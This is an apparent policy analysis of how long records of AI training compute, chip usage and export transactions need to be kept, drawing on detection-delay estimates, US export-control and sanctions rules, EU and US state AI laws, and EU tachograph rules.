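The average delay, even if accurate, is the wrong figure for D. If delays are exponentially distributed and the operator may delete records after the mean delay, 37% of violations will surface when the records could already be gone. With a mean of five years, records must be kept for 6.9 years to cover 75% of violations and 11.5 years to cover 90%. With a mean of two years, those periods fall to 2.8 and 4.6 years. A regulator that can uncover violations sooner gains more by doing so than by asking operators to store records for a decade.

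An operator is most likely to reveal a violation by releasing a model. Once the model is public, outsiders can compare its abilities with the computation that its developer declared, somewhat as Seagate's rivals and customers could see that it was still selling. Establishing a mismatch might take months, and a model only slightly over a threshold might not arouse suspicion.

It is harder to predict when insiders and business partners will reveal a violation. A large training run involves engineers, chip and electricity suppliers, and often a cloud company, any of whom might come forward. The sellers did so in the 750-server case, apparently before any hardware had changed hands, and press reports prompted the investigation of ZTE. But several people at Cadence's subsidiary knew for years and helped to hide the customer's name. A retention rule can therefore only ensure that there are still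 records to check when someone comes forward.

The regulator controls the timing of only one route to discovery, scheduled inspections. Suppose an inspector visits once a year and has an even chance of noticing a given violation each time. The first visit comes on average six months after the violation, and the inspector misses it on average once before noticing it, so the mean delay is a year and a half. The chance that the inspector misses it on all five visits in five years is 3%. If the chance of noticing it is only one in five per visit, the mean delay rises to four and a half years, and about a third of violations are still unnoticed after five visits.

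These figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation, which may be too optimistic because a trick that fools one inspection can fool another. In the case against Yih-Shyan Liaw, whom NDTV Profit describes as a co-founder of Supermicro, prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China when the manufacturer's auditors came to inspect them in August 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants had put out thousands of non-working replicas in their place, and later set up some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

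An inspector who asks each machine for a recent signed usage reading is harder to fool than one who reads stickers, because a replica can't produce that reading. Shavit's sampling scheme goes further by checking what the chips computed, but it works only for chips on the inspector's list, so it would miss a hidden cluster.

For a model that its developer releases, setting D to one year after release seems reasonable, and three years seems cautious. One year is a little longer than it took for suspicion to arise in the Hsu case and much longer than the few months in the 2026 incidents. Three years matches the upper end of the range for ZTE. Neither value is a measured figure for compute violations, and the chip cases may look quick only because they are recent.

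For a run that never leads to a release and is never inspected, keeping records for seven years after the violation would have covered the Cadence case, even up to the BIS letter. But if violations take five years on average to come to light, a quarter of them would still surface after the records were gone. Yearly inspections, each with an even chance of finding the violation, would justify keeping records for five years, provided that the operator can't repeat the same deception at every visit.

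The difference has a large effect on how long records need to be kept. Records from the first day of a three-month run need to be kept for 19 months if the model is released three months after the run ends, suspicion arises a year after release, and securing the records takes another month. For a hidden 14-month run that crosses the threshold on its last day, the period is eight years and three months if D is seven years, or six years and three months with working inspections.

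## When the clock starts under US export-control and sanctions rules

US export-control and sanctions rules specify how long companies must keep records and which event starts the period. The period is five years for export controls and now ten for sanctions. Each matches the limitation period, the time after a violation within which the law allows a penalty or prosecution to start. Neither seems to be based on an estimate of how long violations stay hidden.

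### Five years from the latest event

BIS, which enforces export controls, sets the period for export records in section 762.6 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Under BIS's *§ 762.6 Period of retention*, a company must keep its records of a transaction for five years from whichever of these events comes last:

- the export from the United States, or the provision of financing, transport or other services to certain users linked to weapons proliferation
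- any known reexport, transfer within a country, transshipment or diversion of the item
- any other end of the transaction, in writing or otherwise
- for requests to join a foreign boycott, the day the company receives the request

Suppose a company exports a chip in March 2026. If nothing else happens, the company may delete the records in March 2031. If it knows that the buyer reexported the chip in June 2029, it must keep them until June 2034, more than eight years after the original export.

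This only works if the exporter learns of the reexport in time. If the buyer secretly resells the chip abroad in June 2029 and the exporter hears of it in 2032, the exporter may have legally deleted the records in 2031. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the export regulations define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability. If "known" has the same meaning in section 762.6, an exporter can't ignore strong signs of a diversion. Even so, an exporter that tracks its chips may have to keep records longer than one that doesn't.

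The same structure would suit the earlier proposal to restart a base model's period whenever someone trains further from its weights. A company knows about its own later training, but it may never learn who else has trained from weights it published. The minimum period therefore has to be long enough to be useful even if it never restarts.

Under section 762.6, a company also may not destroy a record that BIS or any other government agency has requested, even informally, unless that agency gives written permission. This applies even if the company has already kept the record for more than five years. An informal request might take a day, whereas the examples above allowed a month for securing records (I in the retention sum). The agency still has to know which company to ask, and ask before the records are gone.

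### Why record periods follow limitation periods

A record period shorter than the limitation period would let a violator lawfully delete evidence while a penalty was still possible, and a longer one would seldom help to impose a penalty. Equal periods are therefore a natural choice, but they can still end on different days because the limitation period runs from the violation, while the record period runs from events in the transaction.

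The usual time limit for bringing a case under US federal law is five years. Mondaq's *Senate Democrats Introduce FCPA Statute Of Limitations Bill* (2026), an article on foreign bribery, cites one general five-year provision for criminal cases and another for civil ones. It adds that in a conspiracy case the five years start only with the last act that furthers the conspiracy, and that prosecutors can seek to pause the period while they look for evidence in another country.

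An export case could lose its oldest records before the limitation period for bringing charges ends. If a group ships chips illegally in March 2026 and continues until March 2028, prosecutors have until March 2033 to charge the conspiracy. But the exporter is allowed to delete the records of the first shipment in March 2031, unless a later event has restarted the record-keeping period. A compute rule could avoid this by counting from the last day of the operator's training programme. It could also require records to be kept for a year or two longer than the limitation period, which would be simpler to apply.

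### The Treasury's ten-year rule

On 24 April 2024, President Biden signed a law that doubled the limitation period for violations of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act. Most US sanctions rest on one of these statutes. According to Sidley's *U.S. HR 815 Doubles the Statute of Limitations for Sanctions Violations* (2024), the change also covers some export-control violations, including those related to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons. It does not cover ordinary chip exports, because the limit under the Export Control Reform Act stayed at five years (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024).

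The new ten-year limit does not revive cases that had already expired. It therefore covers violations after 24 April 2019, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. OFAC can meet the deadline by sending a pre-penalty notice, so it doesn't have to finish a case within ten years.

OFAC later raised the record-keeping period from five years to ten, through an interim rule published in September 2024 that took effect on 12 March 2025. It made the rule final without changes on 21 March 2025, in *Reporting, Procedures and Penalties Regulations* (2025).

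For the ten and a half months between the new law and the new record rule, companies could delete records that OFAC might still need. For example, a company could delete the record of a payment made on 1 June 2019 after 1 June 2024, although OFAC had until June 2029 to start a case about it. The same was true of most transactions from late April 2019 to early March 2020. Sidley warned at the time that OFAC might demand ten years of records even before a rule required companies to keep them, but companies could not produce records they had already deleted. A legislature that lengthens the limitation period for compute violations should lengthen the record period on the same day.

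### Objections on storage and EU deletion duties

OFAC received only three relevant comments on its interim rule. One was broadly supportive and asked for guidance on what the rule covered.

Another asked for a delay so that companies could add staff and storage and change their record systems. OFAC replied that companies had already had enough time, because the law dated from April 2024 and the interim rule had allowed a further six months. Its reply gave no estimate of what five more years of storage would cost. The cost may be modest for payment records, and probably would be for hourly chip totals. It would be much higher for the traffic copies in the design by Cankaya's group, where going from five years to ten could mean storing another 5,000 petabytes for 100,000 chips.

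The remaining comment concerned banks that must also follow EU rules against money laundering. According to the commenter, Article 40 of EU Directive 2015/849 requires these banks to delete transaction records after five years because EU authorities regard the records as personal data. The five years start when the business relationship ends for regular clients, and at the transaction for occasional clients.

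How long the US and EU rules conflict depends on the client. Suppose a bank handles a payment subject to both rules in March 2026. The US rule requires the bank to keep the record until March 2036. For an occasional client, the EU rule requires deletion in March 2031, so the bank cannot comply with both rules for the next five years. If a regular client leaves in March 2027, the conflict lasts four years. If the client stays until March 2031 or later, there is no conflict.

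OFAC acknowledged "potential tension" between the two sets of rules but made no exception. It said its enforcement guidelines already let it consider conflicts of law when assessing an apparent violation. A bank that deletes records to obey EU law may therefore get lenient treatment in the United States, but can't be sure of that in advance.

An AI operator with customers in Europe could have the same problem if a US compute rule required ten years of records. The conflict would mostly affect records that identify people, such as customer checks and users' prompts. Hourly totals for a chip need not contain personal data. If the operator stores the two separately from the start, it can delete the personal records early and keep the totals.

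### The attempt to extend the export-control limit

BIS wants the same ten years for export controls. David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, asked a House subcommittee for the change on 24 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). Members of Congress have since tried three routes:

- **A House bill.** Representatives Mackenzie and Castro introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8202* (2026) on 6 April. It would give BIS ten years from a violation to issue a charging letter, and prosecutors ten years from its latest date to bring an indictment. The Foreign Affairs Committee voted 44 to 0 on 22 April to send it to the full House, as CongressDocket's *H.R. 8202* (2026) records.
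- **The annual defence bill.** In June, Mackenzie submitted the same text as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to Marvin (2026), in *Lucy Marvin's Maritime Musings*.
- **A Senate bill.** Senators Husted and Warner introduced S. 5380, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026), on 7 August. OurCongress' *S. 5380* (2026) lists it as being with the Senate Banking Committee.

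As of early December 2026, none of the three appears to have become law. The defence bill is the most likely route, because Congress has passed one every year for half a century, and the separate bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027. Eastland reported on 4 December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment in the final defence package. Her report does not mention the ten-year limit, and the final text was not yet public, so it was unclear whether the amendment would be included.

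The five-year record rule also appears to be unchanged. Its current wording carries a date of February 2025, and all three proposals would lengthen only the limitation period. If one of them passed, BIS would still have to amend its own record rule, as OFAC did. Until then, export controls would have the same mismatch that sanctions had in 2024:

| Rules | Limitation period | Record period |
|---|---|---|
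| Sanctions until 24 April 2024 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Sanctions from then until 12 March 2025 | 10 years | 5 years |
| Sanctions since 12 March 2025 | 10 years | 10 years |
| Export controls in December 2026 | 5 years | 5 years |
| Export controls if a bill passes and BIS does not act | 10 years | 5 years |

In the last row, BIS could bring a case over an illegal March 2026 export until March 2036, but the exporter could delete its records in March 2031.

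### Transactions and the later use of chips

Section 762.6 covers transaction records, such as those showing who bought a chip and where it went, so a company can fully comply without having any record of what the chip computed. BIS carried out 1,786 post-shipment checks abroad in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. An officer doing one of these checks can see whether a server is where it should be, but can't tell by looking at it what it was used to train six months earlier.

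Until recently, BIS also held that its rules did not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that advice and describes a new rule that departs from it, in effect since 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s, citing TechCrunch.

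The rule can apply to chips that a data centre installed long ago. If the centre later starts to provide restricted access, the party responsible needs permission from BIS, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). BIS also expects suppliers to obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including checks on who owns those customers.

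This brings export control closer to compute regulation, but the records are still about customers. The limit applies to how much computing power a customer can access, regardless of how they use it. At peak speed, 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so a customer could stay just below the limit and still train a model above the EU's threshold. Jones Day adds that a supplier also needs a licence if remote access is used to train models for entities in the listed countries. Customer checks alone won't show whether that has happened, but a record of training jobs might.

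Counting from the end of a transaction suits rented computing fairly well. If a customer rents chips from January 2027 to December 2029 and the end of the contract counts as the end of the transaction, the provider would keep the contract records until December 2034, at least five years after any training run under the contract. A company that trains on its own chips has no such contract, so a compute rule needs to start the clock at an event that occurs in both cases, such as the last day of the run.

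According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS maintains that its restrictions have covered this kind of remote access since 2023, although many companies believed otherwise. If BIS is right, a rental that began in January 2024 could lead to a penalty until at least January 2029. A data centre that thought the rental was outside the rules had little reason to keep evidence of how the customer used the chips, even if that evidence could now help its defence. This is a reason to require basic usage totals from all large clusters, not only those that a current restriction covers.

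The chip bills in the defence package would not fill this gap. Eastland reports that the Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. At the end of November, Nvidia announced it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to adopt software that can track its processors' locations for government audits. Location records would help find diverted chips, but an inspector checking a FLOP threshold also needs to know how long the chips ran and what workloads they ran.

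### Penalties and treaty inspections

For a domestic compute rule, the limitation period gives a rough upper bound on how long records can help to impose a penalty. The bound, counted from the first day of the run, is the time to the violation plus the limitation period. For the hidden 14-month run that crosses a threshold on its last day, the bound is six years and two months with a five-year limit, or eleven years and two months with a ten-year limit. The previous section's figure for the same run was eight years and three months, which allowed seven years for detection. Under a five-year limit, a violation detected in the last two years of that period would usually be found too late for a penalty, though a company can agree to pause the limit, as Cadence did.

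A treaty inspector may need old records even when nobody can be punished. Suppose a government says it has declared all its large training runs under an agreement, and in 2034 an inspector finds signs of an undeclared run from 2027. The other parties would want to know whether the declaration was false and whether the government still has the weights from that run. They might also want to recheck its other declarations. They would need the records for this whether or not a court could still hear a case, so a treaty's record period should not simply copy a domestic limitation period.

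On the other hand, old runs lose technical importance quickly. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a developer five years later could match a 10²⁵ FLOP model with about 4 × 10²² FLOP, far less than most rules try to control. The computing advantage from a hidden run could therefore become small before a ten-year record-keeping period ended. The other parties would still care whether the government had lied about the run, but to check that, they may need only the totals and hashes, which take up little space.

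## Retention periods in current AI laws

No AI law adopted by the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires anyone to keep chip-level usage records. These laws require developers to keep documents about their models, mostly for five or ten years, and some of the EU documents include a figure for training compute. The table lists these duties as of early December 2026, along with a US proposal on cloud customers. "Not stated" means the text gives a retention period but not the event that starts it.

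| Law | What to keep | How long | Counted from | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years | Market launch or first use | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Not stated | The same dates |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | Documentation of general-purpose models | 10 years | Market launch | August 2025 |
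| California SB 53 | Information redacted from published documents | 5 years | Not stated | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 5 years | Not stated | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | 5 years | Not stated | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit reports | Deployment plus 5 years | End of deployment | 1 January 2028 |
| US cloud-customer proposal | Customers' identities | 2 years | Last use or closure of the account | Not in force |

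### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after placing the system on the market or putting it into service. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that controls a safety function in a machine. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider must also keep its quality-management papers, the decisions of certifying bodies and its formal declaration that the system complies with the law for the same period. A provider that launches a system in March 2028 must keep all these papers until March 2038, even if it withdraws the system after a year.

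Article 18 also requires each member state to decide how the documents will stay available if the provider goes bankrupt or closes before the ten years are over. New York's law has no such provision. A compute rule would need one, because a start-up could train a model, fail two years later and leave its logs on rented storage that nobody is paying for.

High-risk systems must also log events automatically while they run. Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping* explains that Article 26 gives organisations that use these systems a similar duty. The six months seem to start separately for each entry, when the system writes it. These logs cover the system's operation. A hiring tool's log might show which applications it rejected, but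 it wouldn't show how many chips were used to train the tool.

None of these duties applies yet. Under the 2026 amendments, they start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

### Training compute in EU model documentation

The AI Act's separate duties for general-purpose models come closer to covering compute records. Providers must document how much computation they used to train a model and how long the training took. A non-EU provider's representative in the EU must keep a copy of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, sets the same ten-year period for companies that sign it, including for older versions of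 the documentation. Signatories must also keep records related to serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or the record, whichever is later.

The documentation gives compute only as a total for each model. Suppose a provider reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, and the European Commission doubts the figure three years later. The provider must still have the figure, but neither the Act nor the code sets a retention period for the chip logs or cloud bills behind it. If the provider has deleted those records, the Commission might have no way to check whether the figure was true.

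The ten-year period also starts only when the model goes on the market, so it may never start for a large base model that a company uses only to train cheaper ones.

### Five years in California, New York and Illinois

All three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish a transparency report when they deploy such a model. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

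Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* state this rule in nearly the same sentence. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The other two take effect a year later. Illinois also has an audit duty that the other two states lack, which starts in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

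None of the three laws specifies when the five years begin. The period seems most likely to start at publication, because that is when the developer redacts the document. But a company that finishes a risk assessment in January 2027 and publishes a redacted summary that July could argue that the period ends in January 2032 rather than July 2032. The New York office that administers the RAISE Act can adopt rules to implement it, so it could settle the question in New York.

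New York's RAISE Act originally set a longer period. The version the governor signed in December 2025 required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed plus five years, according to National Law Review. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. For a model deployed for three years, the amendment shortens the period from about eight years to five.

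Illinois uses the longer formula for audit reports. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years". The law doesn't say which model. DLA Piper (2026) takes it to mean as long as the developer deploys a frontier model, plus five years. On that reading, a company that always has some frontier model deployed can never delete a report. If the period instead depended on a single model, deployed from 2028 to 2030, it would end in 2035. A compute rule that counts from the end of deployment should therefore specify which model it means.

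The Illinois definition of "deploy" covers some limited releases. It includes giving a third party access to a model for use, unless the main purpose is research, development or evaluation. It does not include a model used only inside the company that developed it. Claude Mythos Preview would probably count as deployed if Anthropic's cybersecurity partners used it to secure their own systems.

### Access, penalties and the missing compute figure

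A duty to keep records is of limited use if no inspector can demand them. DLA Piper notes that the Illinois law gives no state body an explicit right to see unredacted audit reports. Auditors may also lack copies of the underlying evidence, because the developer can forbid them to copy or remove materials.

New York's penalty clause has another gap. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but only for listed failures:

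- failing to publish or transmit a required document
- making certain false or misleading statements
- failing to report a safety incident
- failing to follow the developer's own framework.

The list doesn't include deleting unredacted information too early. Illinois's engrossed bill, the version that passed its first chamber, has a similar list that also includes failure to have an audit. In both states, a developer could make a retention promise enforceable by writing it into its framework. For example, if OpenAI promised in its framework to keep training logs for three years, deleting them after one year would breach the framework and could lead to a penalty.

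The bigger problem for compute verification is that these laws depend on training compute, which developers don't have to publish. The basic transparency report covers only the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and similar matters. As in the earlier example of a base model trained in two stages, a developer that deletes the older logs could claim a total below the threshold, and the remaining records would not disprove it. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements, and a signed compute total would be a sensible addition.

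### Cloud customers and chip tracking

When a developer rents chips, the cloud company also keeps records. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The companies would have to keep the identification records for two years after the customer last used the account or closed it.

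The proposal doesn't appear to have become final. It was based partly on the 2023 executive order on AI, which is no longer in force, but also on an earlier order on malicious cyber activity. The 2026 export rule on remote access, described in the previous section, now addresses some of the same issues through checks on data-centre customers.

Two years would be enough in simple cases. If a customer trains a model from January to March 2027 and then closes the account, the cloud company must keep the identification records until the end of March 2029. An inspector who becomes suspicious in mid-2028, a year after the model's release, can still find out who rented the chips, but probably couldn't in mid-2030. If the customer keeps the account open for other work, the two years don't start until that work ends. A customer with something to hide could therefore get the records deleted sooner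 by opening a separate account for each training run.

California also seems to have considered a duty on cloud providers. According to an analysis of the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) as it stood on 2 September 2025, the bill would have required operators of computing clusters to obtain information about their customers. The official digest of the law that passed later that month doesn't mention this duty. Legislators may have dropped it, or the analysis may have been wrong.

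The main federal bills on chip tracking and remote access, as introduced in 2025, also set no specific retention periods for these records. The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department keep a register of where controlled chips are and who uses them, but doesn't specify how long to keep it. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use of chips without setting a separate period for usage records. If the Commerce Department added either measure to its export regulations, the general five-year rule would probably apply.

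### Why the EU sets two periods

A high-risk system's documentation describes its design, which can cause harm for as long as people use the system. Ten years is also a common period in EU product-safety law. Logs mostly help people notice and investigate recent faults, so many lose their value sooner.

Privacy is a better explanation than storage costs for the difference between the six-month and ten-year periods. A hiring tool's logs, for example, may identify job applicants, and Article 19 makes its retention period subject to data protection law. Storage costs probably explain little, because an ordinary hard disk can hold the logs for either period. If the tool handles 10,000 applications a day and writes 10 kilobytes about each one, it produces about 18 gigabytes of logs in six months and 365 gigabytes in ten years.

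A compute rule could also use two periods. Operators could keep totals, hashes and a registry of training runs for as long as the EU requires for technical documentation. They could keep transcripts, weight snapshots and traffic copies, which are bulkier and more sensitive, for a shorter period like the one the EU sets for logs.

Six months would still be too short. In an earlier example, the inspector needed the first day's records to last 19 months: three for training, three until release, twelve until suspicion arose, and one to secure the records. Under a six-month rule, the operator could delete those records when the model was released. If training took nine months, the operator could delete the first day's records three months before it ended.

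The EU can accept a short retention period for logs partly because the product remains available for testing. An authority that has doubts about a hiring tool in its eighth year can give it new applications and see what it does. But nobody can measure from a model's finished weights how many FLOP went into training it. If the operator deleted the detailed records before anyone checked the total, an inspector has to rely on the operator's claim. A compute rule with separate periods for details and totals should therefore let the operator delete the details only after an inspector has used them to verify the totals, or after a minimum period long enough for suspicion to arise.

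Article 19 of the EU AI Act covers only logs under the provider's control, but a developer that rents its chips may never control the chip logs. If a compute rule copied that wording and applied only to developers, the cloud company could delete the most reliable records of a run without breaking the rule. The rule should instead require whoever runs the chips to keep the chip logs, and require the developer to keep the records that only it has, such as the training data and settings.

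## Sizing on-chip memory and download intervals, with the tachograph as model

A chip that records its own use has limited memory, so the operator has to copy the records elsewhere before new ones overwrite them. The tachograph, a device carried by most lorries and buses in the EU, has the same problem. It records when the vehicle moves and who is driving, so that officers can check whether drivers took the rest the law requires. Digital tachographs became compulsory in new vehicles in May 2006, according to CVRT's *Tachograph Equipment*, an Irish guide to the rules.

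### What a tachograph records

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) requires digital tachographs to record distance, speed, time, the driver's identity and activity, and any faults or signs of tampering. Newer models also record the vehicle's position at points such as the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving.

Tachograph records go into two memories. The vehicle unit, fixed in the cab, covers one vehicle whoever drives it, and the driver card, a personal smart card, covers one driver in any vehicle. The European Union's *Regulation 2135/98* (1998), which introduced this system to stop common abuses of paper records, called for a reliable record of the driver's last few days and the vehicle's last several months. AI records could likewise include a log for each chip, listing the jobs it ran, and a log for each training run, listing the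 chips it used. An operator who left a run out of one log would also have to falsify the other.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016) requires a tachograph's vehicle unit to store about 365 days of driver activity, but speed for each second of only the last 24 hours the vehicle was moving. A chip could likewise keep power readings for each second of the past day and hourly summaries for a year. A day of per-second readings would have been enough for OpenAI's September incident, in which an alert came after 15 minutes, provided someone copied the readings before they were overwritten.

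### Memory, downloads and storage

EU law sets three periods for tachograph data:

| | Vehicle unit | Driver card |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in the device | About 365 days | At least 28 days, or 56 on newer cards |
| Longest interval between downloads | 90 days | 28 days |
| Storage by the firm | At least a year | At least a year |

The download intervals come from *Commission Regulation (EU) No 581/2010* (2010), which also requires firms to download data without losing any, but does not cover detailed speed data. Regulation 165/2014 requires firms to keep paper sheets and printouts for at least a year after use, and the EU's separate regulation on driving time sets a retention period of one year from recording for downloaded files.

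A download makes a digitally signed copy of the records and leaves the originals in place, so an officer can compare the two until the device overwrites the originals. Since the vehicle unit holds about a year of data, the downloads don't let officers look much further back. They mainly protect against loss and let officers check records at the firm's office. A compute rule would need the copies to last longer than the originals. The 19 months in the earlier example would apply to the operator's copies, and the chip would only have to keep its records until those copies are safely stored.

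To see how long that is, suppose an operator must download at least every *d* days. Just after a download, every record has a copy. When the next download is due, the oldest record without a copy is *d* days old, and if the download is *s* days late, that record is *d + s* days old. The memory, M, must still hold it:

**M ≥ d + s**

With 365 days of memory and a 90-day interval, a firm can download 275 days late without losing records, so it can miss three downloads in a row and make the fourth on day 360. A 28-day card with a 28-day interval leaves no margin, so a driver who works every day starts losing records as soon as a download is late. A 56-day card allows for one missed download. British law partly makes up for the card's small margin by requiring extra downloads, for instance as soon as a firm learns that a card is damaged or about to overwrite its data.

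### Days and entries

The tachograph's 365 days of memory amount to a set number of entries. The European Commission assumes 256 changes of activity a day in each vehicle, or 93,440 a year. A vehicle with twice as many changes could fill its memory in six months, so its firm could safely miss only one download.

This would be a bigger problem for a compute log with one entry per job, because the operator controls the number of jobs. If the log has room for 100,000 entries, a program that starts a trivial job every second can overwrite the whole log in 28 hours. Hourly summaries avoid this, because a chip writes 24 a day however many jobs it runs.

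Tachographs have some protection against this kind of flooding. The vehicle unit keeps the five longest power cuts of the past year and the longest from each of the last ten days with a cut, so a burst of short cuts can't push out a long one. But it is only required to keep the ten most recent attempted security breaches of each type, so an eleventh attempt can erase the first. A chip should always keep its first few tampering alerts.

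The European Commission counts only days with recorded activity towards the download interval. A lorry that runs once a week takes 630 calendar days to reach 90 such days, but the vehicle unit must hold its midnight odometer readings for only 365 calendar days. If the firm had no duty to prevent data loss, it could wait until the first 265 days of readings were gone. Britain's *Part VI Drivers’ Hours*, in the Transport Act 1968, instead sets a period of 90 calendar days, which ends early if the firm downloads sooner. Calendar days are also better for AI chips, because an inspector needs records from idle chips to confirm that they were idle.

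### The move from 28 to 56 days

Since the end of 2024, drivers stopped at the roadside have had to produce records for the current day and the previous 56 days, up from 28. The industry news site Trans.info reported that the longer period required new driver cards with more memory.

The articles of the regulation give no reason for the change, but the rules on rest suggest one. A driver who shortens a weekly rest must make up the time by the end of the third week after it, so an officer may need four weeks of records to see whether the driver did. With 28 days of records, the officer can see the whole period only if the stop happens just as it ends. An officer who stops the driver ten days later can't see the first ten days, which may include the shortened rest. With 56 days of records, officers have another four weeks to check.

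The regulations give no figures for how many more offences officers find with the longer window, or for how often firms lose data by downloading late. They are a useful model of how the periods fit together, but they don't show that 56, 90 or 365 days is the right length.

The change also shows how slowly a longer requirement takes effect when the memory is built into the device. A driver card can be valid for up to five years, so a 28-day card issued in early 2024 could still be in use in early 2029 unless national authorities require a replacement. A later rule couldn't add memory to AI chips already in use either, so it makes sense to build in more than the first rule requires.

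### How much memory a chip needs

Hourly summaries take up very little space. At 1 kB each, the 8,760 summaries in a year total about 8.8 MB. The longest period suggested so far, eight years and three months for a hidden 14-month run, would need about 72 MB.

Hashes of weight snapshots need even less memory. At Shavit's average of one snapshot every ten days, a chip takes about 365 in ten years, which at 32 bytes per hash is about 12 kB. Because the timing is random, some chips will take more, but room for 450 hashes (14.4 kB) would be enough for all but about one chip in 100,000.

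If every chip stored ten years of hashes, an inspector who became suspicious long after a run could check chips that nobody had sampled. The operator would still need to have the matching transcripts.

Memory that an operator can't alter is harder to provide than ordinary storage, but a chip needs very little of it. Each hourly summary can include the hash of the one before, so changing any summary breaks the chain from that point on. The chip then needs to protect only the latest hash and a count of the summaries. An operator could still erase the summaries from ordinary storage, but couldn't hide the erasure.

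### How often to download

Since a chip can hold years of summaries, its memory is unlikely to fill up between downloads. The greater risk is losing records when a board fails. If failures are equally likely on any day, each one destroys, on average, half a download interval of records. The table shows the effect for a cluster of 100,000 chips, on the hypothetical assumption that 5% fail each year and nobody can recover their memory.

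| Download interval | Average loss per failed chip | Chip-hours without records per year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 5.4 million |
| 28 days | 14 days | 1.7 million |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 420,000 |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 60,000 |

With 90-day downloads, the missing records could cover almost two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, at about 2.8 million H100-hours each. It would be hard to assemble a run from chips that fail at different times, but an inspector doing compute accounting would have to count those hours as unexplained. Daily downloads would reduce the unexplained hours to about 2% of a run.

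Daily downloads should also be much easier for a data centre, whose chips are already on a network, than for a haulage firm, whose lorries may be away for weeks. The on-chip memory then serves mainly as a backup for network failures and as a check on the operator's copies. Even a 30-day outage would require only 31 days of memory, and inspections are the main reason to have more.

### When inspections are further apart than the memory allows

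If an inspector reads the chips directly every V days and the memory holds only the last M days of records, the first V − M days after each visit go unexamined. With yearly visits and 90 days of memory, that is 275 days, or three-quarters of the year. An operator who knows the schedule could start a three-month run the day after a visit, and the chips would overwrite the last records of it about six months before the next visit.

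The operator's downloads can fill this gap only if the inspector can trust them. For example, if the inspector receives a hash of each day's download, the operator can't rewrite the file later. Without such a safeguard, the memory has to cover the inspection interval plus any delay. Yearly visits that may be three months late require 15 months of memory, or about 11 MB of hourly summaries.

That is long enough if the inspector keeps the totals from each visit and adds them up. An inspector who starts over at each visit, like an officer checking a tachograph at the roadside, also needs the memory to reach back to the start of the run. For a 14-month run, the memory would then have to cover 29 months, which takes about 21 MB.

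A running total also helps when the detailed records are gone. Two odometer readings show how far a lorry went between them, even if nobody knows on which days. Likewise, a FLOP counter that never resets would show how much a chip computed during an unexamined period. An inspector could not tell which runs the computation belonged to, but could check whether there was enough of it for a violation.

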